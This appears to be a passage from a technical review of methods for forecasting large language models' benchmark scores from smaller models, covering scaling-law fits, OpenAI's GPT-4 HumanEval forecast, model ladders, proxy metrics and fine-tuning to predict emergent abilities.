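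The selection of tasks probably does not explain the good result. Gadre and colleagues report that including tasks such as MMLU, on which their models scored close to chance, does not invalidate their findings. A task on which every model guesses adds a constant to the average error, and a constant is easy to predict. But the curve would overestimate the error of a larger model that learned some of these tasks. If accuracy on five of the 46 jumped from 25 to 75 per cent, the average error over all 46 would fall 5.4 points further than the curve predicted. The 17-task average would not change if the five were among the excluded tasks.

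The average over the 17 tasks counts HellaSwag twice, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with ten. Predictions for single tasks were much less accurate than the prediction for the average, probably because errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. The researchers leave accurate forecasts for single tasks to future work. When Lourie and colleagues later sorted all 46 tasks, they classed only 39 per cent as predictable.

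### The GPT-4 forecast

A forecaster can remove doubts about hindsight by recording a prediction before the result exists. OpenAI did this for GPT-4's performance on HumanEval. It registered its predictions before training ended and used only information from before training began. The forecast relied on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and on the formula

−mean of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

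where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is compute, and α and k are positive constants.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The formula uses the logarithm of a pass rate, which is undefined if a model never succeeds, and very low rates are hard to measure. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, it takes about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. OpenAI divided the remaining problems into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and made a prediction for each group.

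The graph in the technical report covers the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI writes that the predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the prediction on the easiest group. OpenAI set the groups and made the predictions before it had the results, so it could not have chosen problems to fit GPT-4's scores. But it could choose which group to plot after seeing all six results, and readers have only its brief description of the others. Outsiders also cannot repeat the forecast, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

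The forecast also used the average logarithm of the pass rate, whereas the usual score is the average pass rate itself. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50 per cent of attempts and another in 0.5 per cent. Its average pass rate is about 25 per cent, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a rate of only 5 per cent, because logarithms weight the harder problem heavily. GPT-4 scored 67.0 per cent on HumanEval as a whole. To predict that number, OpenAI would have had to convert its forecasts back into ordinary pass rates and add an estimate for the 15 hardest problems, about which the small models' results gave little information.

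### Clusters of similar difficulty

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, tried to forecast the score on a whole benchmark, including the questions that are hard to predict. They trained eight models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters and used them to forecast a model with 70 billion. Each small model answered every question 100 times, which gave a list of success rates for each question in order of model size. The researchers removed questions that none of the small models ever solved. They then grouped questions with similar lists into clusters of at least ten and fitted the curve

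accuracy = g + (1 − g) × exp(−a × C^(−b) − c)

to each cluster, where g is the accuracy from guessing and a, b and c are constants.

Clustering helps because this formula treats all the questions in a cluster as equally hard. If two questions have losses of 1 and 3 nats on the right answer, a model gets them right with probabilities of 37 and 5 per cent, or 21 per cent on average. Their average loss is 2 nats, which corresponds to only 14 per cent. For losses with a mean of μ and a small variance of σ², the average probability is approximately

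exp(−μ) × (1 + σ²/2)

so the error is small when the questions in a cluster have similar losses.

Xu and colleagues kept only clusters whose curves rose clearly and had a high enough ceiling. For example, they required c to be below 1, which excludes any cluster whose accuracy would level off below about 37 per cent if guessing never succeeds. The remaining clusters contained 94 per cent of the questions in MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 77 per cent of those in MATH (a set of competition problems) and 53 per cent of those in BIG-Bench Hard. They forecast the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these questions, then used a smooth curve to convert it into a score for the whole benchmark. The curve had to convert 0 per cent to 0 per cent and 100 per cent to 100 per cent.

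Across eight benchmarks, the forecasts missed by 1.55 percentage points on average and by 2.68 at worst. Forecasts extrapolated directly from the full scores missed by 3.10 points on average and by 6.00 at worst.

As described, the method uses only small models to decide which questions to keep, which largely answers the objection that an analyst picks the right items afterwards. However, an appendix describes lists of nine success rates, although there were only eight small models. If the ninth rate came from the 70-billion-parameter model, the clusters depended on the result being forecast. The main text explicitly rules this out, so "nine" may be a slip.

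The conversion to the full score raises a bigger doubt, because Xu and colleagues fitted the curve partly to the results of Qwen2-72B, an Alibaba model nearly the same size as their target. Without it, the average error rose to 2.65 points, and the error on MATH rose from 0.79 to 3.99. Qwen2-72B had already attempted the questions that the small models could not do, so its results supplied the missing information. Simply assuming that the new model would match Qwen2-72B on every benchmark would have given an average error of 2.62 points. The method does make good use of the extra model, since adding it to the direct extrapolation hardly helped. But a developer training a model larger than any before it would have no results from a model of similar size to use.

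The researchers also compared versions of their method by how well each predicted the same 70-billion-parameter model. A standard clustering algorithm gave an average error of 2.51 points, and keeping all the clusters gave 2.61. If they chose the final version because of these comparisons, its average error of 1.55 is too low an estimate of its error on a new model. They also reused the clusters to forecast a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters. Over seven benchmarks, the average error was 3.11 points, compared with 3.95 for direct extrapolation, but the largest error was 8.11, compared with 7.86. The advantage seems real, but smaller than in the main experiment.

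The method makes no forecast of its own for questions that no small model can solve, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate when a model will begin to solve them. Whether a question counts as unsolvable depends partly on the number of attempts. If each of the six models made 100 attempts at the harder of the two HumanEval problems that Hu and colleagues describe, there would be about a one-in-three chance that every attempt failed. With 300 attempts each, the chance would be about 4 per cent. Xu and colleagues reduced the risk of wrongly counting a question as unsolvable by also testing the copies saved just before and after each model.

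More attempts would not help with the ten-item example, because each model there solves an item either every time or never. At scale 22, the filter would keep only the three solved items, giving a score of 100 per cent when the full score was 30 per cent. The conversion curve must give 100 per cent for the whole test when the score on the selected items is 100 per cent, so it could not fit even the existing results. The method works better when the small models answer many questions correctly on some attempts but not others. Xu and colleagues found it less satisfactory for forecasting the performance of models with about 10 billion parameters, because the models available for comparison are so small that they fail many of the questions on every attempt.

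## How well have task scores been forecast for larger models?

Forecasting a new model's score is harder than fitting a curve to known scores. In the September 2022 exchange, Christiano proposed testing whether someone who had not seen a large model's score on a task could predict it from small models. The forecaster could use the definition of success, the small models' losses, and how much those models' probabilities varied from item to item. Christiano expected the forecast to succeed and was willing to make the claim precise enough for a bet.

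Keeping the large model's score from the forecaster matters because several formulas can fit the same past results. Suppose three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, score 1, 2 and 4 points above chance. A rule that doubles the margin at every step fits these scores exactly, and so does a rule that adds 1 point, then 2, then 3 and so on. Three steps later, the first rule gives 32 points above chance and the second gives 16. A researcher who knows that the large model scored 32 will prefer the doubling rule, and the graph will look like a successful forecast. Leaving the large model out of the fit does not prevent this if its score influenced the choice of formula, metric or tasks.

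### From compute to loss to accuracy

The most detailed forecasts for single tasks come from Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used it to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The small models had the same architecture and data mixture as the large ones.

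The forecast has two steps. The first predicts task loss, here the penalty in bits per byte of the right answer, from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The second step converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b − a / (1 + exp[−k × (L − L₀)])

The researchers fitted all the constants separately for each task. For MMLU, b is 1.00, a is 0.74, k is 4.83 and L₀ is 0.62, so accuracy rises from about 26 per cent at very high loss towards 100 per cent as the loss falls. The curve is steepest at L₀, where its slope is a × k/4. An error of 0.01 in the predicted loss can therefore change the forecast by up to 0.9 percentage points on MMLU, and by up to 2.3 points on HellaSwag, where k is 12.74.

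The table gives the errors in percentage points. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and OpenBookQA tests elementary science. Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing task loss with ordinary loss on C4, the collection of web pages.

| Task | Questions | Task loss, 7B | Task loss, 13B | C4 loss, 7B | C4 loss, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
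| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| SIQA | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Average | | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Loss on general text gave the smaller average error for both models, even though it does not depend on the task. Its advantage comes mainly from the two ARC tests, however. Task loss did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions and so the least noise. Bhagia and colleagues suspect that C4 resembles some of these tasks, and warn that loss on C4 may work less well for tasks on other subjects.

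The final error can be small even when both steps are inaccurate, because their errors can partly cancel out. For the 7-billion-parameter model on SIQA, the second step's error was 4.7 per cent of the actual score when given the true task loss, but only 2.0 per cent when given the predicted loss. On ARC Easy the errors of the two steps added up, so using the predicted loss raised the error from 4.5 to 9.4 per cent.

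The researchers also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account, since accuracy depends on them too. When they knew its true value, this loss predicted accuracy slightly better than task loss did. The average error in extrapolating it was similar to that for task loss, but the full forecasts were worse, missing by more than 5 points on average. Its values fall within a narrow range, so a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a change of less than 0.05 nats in this loss separates guessing from 83 per cent accuracy.

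The two large models used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model in the ladder, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. All 16 small models in the ladder together used about 1 per cent of the compute of the two large models combined. The researchers later applied the same ladder to a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens, which used almost 600 times as much compute as the largest ladder model. The errors grew, but the tasks with the least noise remained the easiest to predict.

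Bhagia and colleagues chose the tasks from an existing collection and left out two, BoolQ and Winogrande, because their results were noisy. Including them would have left the average relative error for the 7-billion-parameter model almost unchanged, at just under 6 per cent. Hindsight is a bigger concern in the choice of loss, because the researchers compared the alternatives by their errors on the large models. The test was therefore not blind, although both formulas came from earlier work, which left less room for adjustment.

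### When small models can only guess

In all these forecasts, the researchers scored each possible answer separately and counted the one with the lowest loss as the model's choice. The prompt does not list the options in this format, and small models do better than chance. In the more familiar format, the prompt lists the options and the model has to name a letter, which models cannot do reliably until they have several billion parameters.

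Bhagia and colleagues could not use the ladder to forecast accuracy in the lettered format. During training, the accuracy of both large models was at chance at first, then improved rapidly, then improved slowly. The rapid phase came at about the same point on every task, around 70,000 steps into training for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the larger one. No single S-shaped curve fitted all three phases.

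The researchers therefore fitted the second step to scores the large models reached after the rapid phase. They used scores from up to halfway through training for the smaller model and up to a quarter of the way through for the larger. The forecasts for MMLU missed by only 0.3 and 0.4 points. This method can help a developer predict a run's final scores, but it does not predict the jump, which had already happened.

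### Predicting accuracy directly

A forecaster can also skip the loss. Owen had fitted accuracy directly to compute in 2024, and Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed a formula with only two constants:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy and C is training compute. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that chance performance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. The formula resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-4 but predicts the usual benchmark score directly.

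Under the formula, scores can rise sharply without a break in the underlying trend. Suppose α is 0.3 and a model scores 0.1 per cent. Each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, so the next four scores are about 3, 18, 42 and 65 per cent. A forecaster could predict the rise from the first two scores, but only with a test large enough to measure them accurately.

Krajewski and colleagues tested an easier case. They fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores varied too much. They then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. On twelve popular benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible formula with a bend in it had an average error of 2.5 points but did better on six of the twelve benchmarks. Scores therefore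 changed fairly regularly over this increase in compute, but the results are weaker evidence for the particular formula.

Krajewski and colleagues found that direct prediction extrapolated better than two-step prediction on their own models, which they attribute to errors accumulating across the two steps. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. This may be because their direct formula had seven constants to fit to only 16 models, and on one task its predictions did not change with model size at all. Comparing the size of the errors in the two papers does not show which method is better, because Bhagia and colleagues were extrapolating much further.

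The main version of the direct formula also assumes 20 training tokens per parameter. A version with separate terms for parameters and data had an average error of 1.8 points on a set of models that included some with 160 tokens per parameter. That ratio is still well below current practice, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model had more than 570. Krajewski and colleagues left the largest models out when fitting the formula, but they trained all the models for the study and noticed the relation while exploring the results.

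### One score or an average

The 17-task average was easier to forecast than its parts because errors on different tasks partly cancelled out, which does not always happen. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) used versions of Meta's Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters to fit a formula that predicts performance from training compute and prompt length, then tried the formula on other models. The errors below are actual minus predicted scores, in points, and the last column is a simple average of the first three.

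| Model | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 | −1.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | +5.7 | +0.8 | −5.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +6.6 | +26.0 | +5.9 | +12.8 |

The forecast average for the Qwen model was almost exactly right, although two of the three individual forecasts missed by nearly 6 points. The Gemma model scored higher than predicted on all three tasks, so averaging did not help much. Averaging over more tasks will not remove the error if a model's training recipe makes it better at everything than expected for its compute. The forecasts worked best for Llama-2-70B, which belongs to the same family as the fitted models and used about five times as much compute as the larger of them.

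### Forecasts from the start of a run

Another approach is to predict the rest of a training run from its first part. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network called NeuNeu to do this. Its inputs are a model's past accuracy on a task and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 separate tokens of validation text, which an average loss would combine into one figure. Its training data came from 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks.

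NeuNeu used the first 20 per cent of each new run to predict scores for the rest. Its mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves that convert average loss into accuracy. The curves had one advantage, because the researchers gave them the true average loss at the point being predicted. But the curves did not have the run's earlier scores, which turned out to matter most.

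To measure what token losses contributed, Hu and colleagues trained a version of the network without them. About 90 per cent of the improvement came from using a neural network and the history of scores, and the other 10 per cent, or about 0.16 points, came from token losses. A third version, which received the average probability of the validation tokens instead, did worse than the version with no loss information on eight of ten well-known tasks. These results support the view that averaging discards useful information, but the gain from using individual token losses was small.

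The method also worked on unfamiliar training runs, including those of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that mixed attention with another architecture. When the researchers left 13 tasks out of the network's training, it still predicted scores on them better than curves fitted to those tasks did. It picked the better of two training runs 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for the curves. The tasks came from an earlier project, so Hu and colleagues did not choose them to suit the method.

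Yet NeuNeu needs scores from the first fifth of the large model's own run, so it does not predict a large model from small ones alone. From that point, compute grows at most fivefold by the end of the run. The test runs were also public before Hu and colleagues designed the network. Christiano's forecaster would have had to commit to a number before the large model had any scores.

### Measuring loss on expert solutions

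A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to many of the steps in a correct solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use this to compare models on tasks where final answers do little to distinguish them. They pass a worked solution through a model and record, at each token, the probability the model gave it, whether it was the model's top prediction, and how uncertain the prediction was. They average these measurements in various ways, some of which give more weight to rare words or to points where the prediction was uncertain, to produce 80 proxy metrics, including the ordinary average loss on the solution.

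In their first experiment, Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks, including competition mathematics and programming. Other language models wrote the solutions. They fitted a weighted combination of the proxies to the results of a random 60 per cent of the models on four benchmarks. They then tested how well it ranked all 18 models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true scores was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. Ranking the models by their loss on general web text gave a correlation of only 0.36.

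General loss failed badly here, though the conditions were unfavorable. The models had gone through different kinds of further training, which can change reasoning much more than the ability to predict web pages. The combined proxy also had an advantage over loss because it was built using benchmark scores. Since models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, it would be fairer to compare the combined proxy with each model's average score on the four known benchmarks. The best single proxy chosen without the test scores had a correlation of 0.54, so much of the success depended on combining several proxies.

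Another experiment used the proxies, computed from models with 4 to 90 million parameters, to rank 25 training corpora by how well a model with 1 billion parameters would do after training on each. The rankings were as accurate as those based on small models' benchmark scores and took about a ten-thousandth of the compute. But neither experiment predicts an actual score, so a developer could learn which corpus is best without learning whether the resulting model will solve 5 or 50 per cent of the problems.

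The third experiment is closer to Christiano's proposal. Patel and colleagues found that their proxies followed smooth power laws during training, so they could extrapolate from early copies of a model to predict its accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute. Their error was about half that of forecasts based on loss or compute. The forecast was again for later in the same model's training, and the researchers could check it against runs that had already taken place.

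### Later models with the same compute

A forecast can also fail because developers change how they train models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to public models' results from one period and tested them on models from the next. For a given amount of pretraining compute, each curve estimates the score that 98 per cent of finished models will not exceed.

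On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models scoring at or below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. A curve set at a perfect score would also be within 2 points, because it would cover 100 per cent of models, so Zhang and colleagues used a second measure that penalises curves for being too high. On that measure, their curves did about 20 per cent better than a single fixed score that ignored compute. On hard mathematics problems, more than the intended 2 per cent of later models exceeded the curve, because the best score at a given level of compute kept rising.

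The main tests covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they measure whether a relation holds over time, not whether it extends to larger models. The result for mathematics could recur in other forecasts, because a law fitted to one training recipe may correctly describe what that recipe would have achieved with more compute and still underestimate the next model if the recipe changes.

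### Fine-tuning as an early signal

When small models score at chance, a forecaster can fine-tune them on the task and see whether they begin to improve. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied how this affects scaling curves, testing 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. Models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same compute.

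The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which did not include the test questions. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 examples from other multiple-choice tests. The difference between old and new models shrank to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Before this training, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, and it was unclear whether making them larger helped. Afterwards, their scores followed much the same trend as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

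The practice also changed the point at which scores rose above chance. The table shows the MMLU results for older models, including the share of variation in accuracy explained by a straight-line fit against the logarithm of compute.

| Practice examples | Compute where scores leave chance (operations) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
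| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

With 64,000 examples, the threshold fell to less than a twentieth of its original value. Much of the change on MMLU probably came from learning the format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored the answers without listing the options in the prompt, old and new models did about equally well even without practice. Their fine-tuning for GSM8K used about 600,000 mathematics examples, so it may also have taught some mathematics. The regular curves describe what models can do after practice. The researchers fitted them to existing models and did not use them to forecast new ones.

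The original threshold is surprisingly close to the jumps that Bhagia and colleagues observed. Multiplying their models' steps by the batch size and the operations per token puts the rapid phase at about 1.2 × 10²² operations for one model and 1.3 × 10²² for the other. The match could be partly luck, since both step counts are approximate and the threshold depends heavily on training data, as the practice results show. A developer could use the threshold as a rough guide for another model with similar data, but only because other models have already crossed it.

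To predict a threshold that no model has crossed, a forecaster would have to extrapolate from fine-tuned models to no fine-tuning. The figures in the table show how difficult this is. A straight line through the logarithms of the thresholds for 6,400 and 16,000 examples gives 1.7 × 10²² operations without fine-tuning, close to the true value. A line through those for 16,000 and 64,000 examples gives 1.4 × 10²¹, about a tenth of the true value. The good estimate depends on the 6,400-example result, which requires a model within a factor of about 2.3 of the threshold without fine-tuning.

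*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses this shift to fit an "emergence law" that forecasts when an ability will emerge. It reports accurate predictions using as little as a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point. This range is short compared with that of forecasts for tasks already above chance, but the method predicts the event Gwern had asked about. The paper describes the wider problem as unsolved and cautions that the laws may not carry over to other settings. It also leaves open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or only brings out an ability already there.

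### Has anyone passed the blind test?

OpenAI's GPT-4 prediction, which the company registered before training ended, is still the closest to a successful forecast, but it covered only one benchmark. The forecasts by Bhagia and colleagues show that the same kind of prediction can work for several tasks, though the errors of 8 to 11 points on the ARC tests would be large enough to mislead a developer. These results support Christiano's expectation for tasks on which small models already show measurable progress.

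They do not answer Gwern's question about when a flat score will begin to rise. The fine-tuning method addresses that question, but over a much shorter range. It also needs suitable practice material, which is easier to collect for exam questions than for an ability nobody has thought to test. None of these studies forecasts deception or the other behaviours that prompted the discussion in 2022.

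A stricter test is lacking, even though forecasting takes little compute: the ladder of small models used about 1 per cent of the large models' compute. Before training a large model, a developer could publish a list of tasks, a formula for each and the predicted scores. The list could include tasks on which every small model still scores no better than chance. Outsiders could then count both the jumps in score that the forecast predicted and those it missed.
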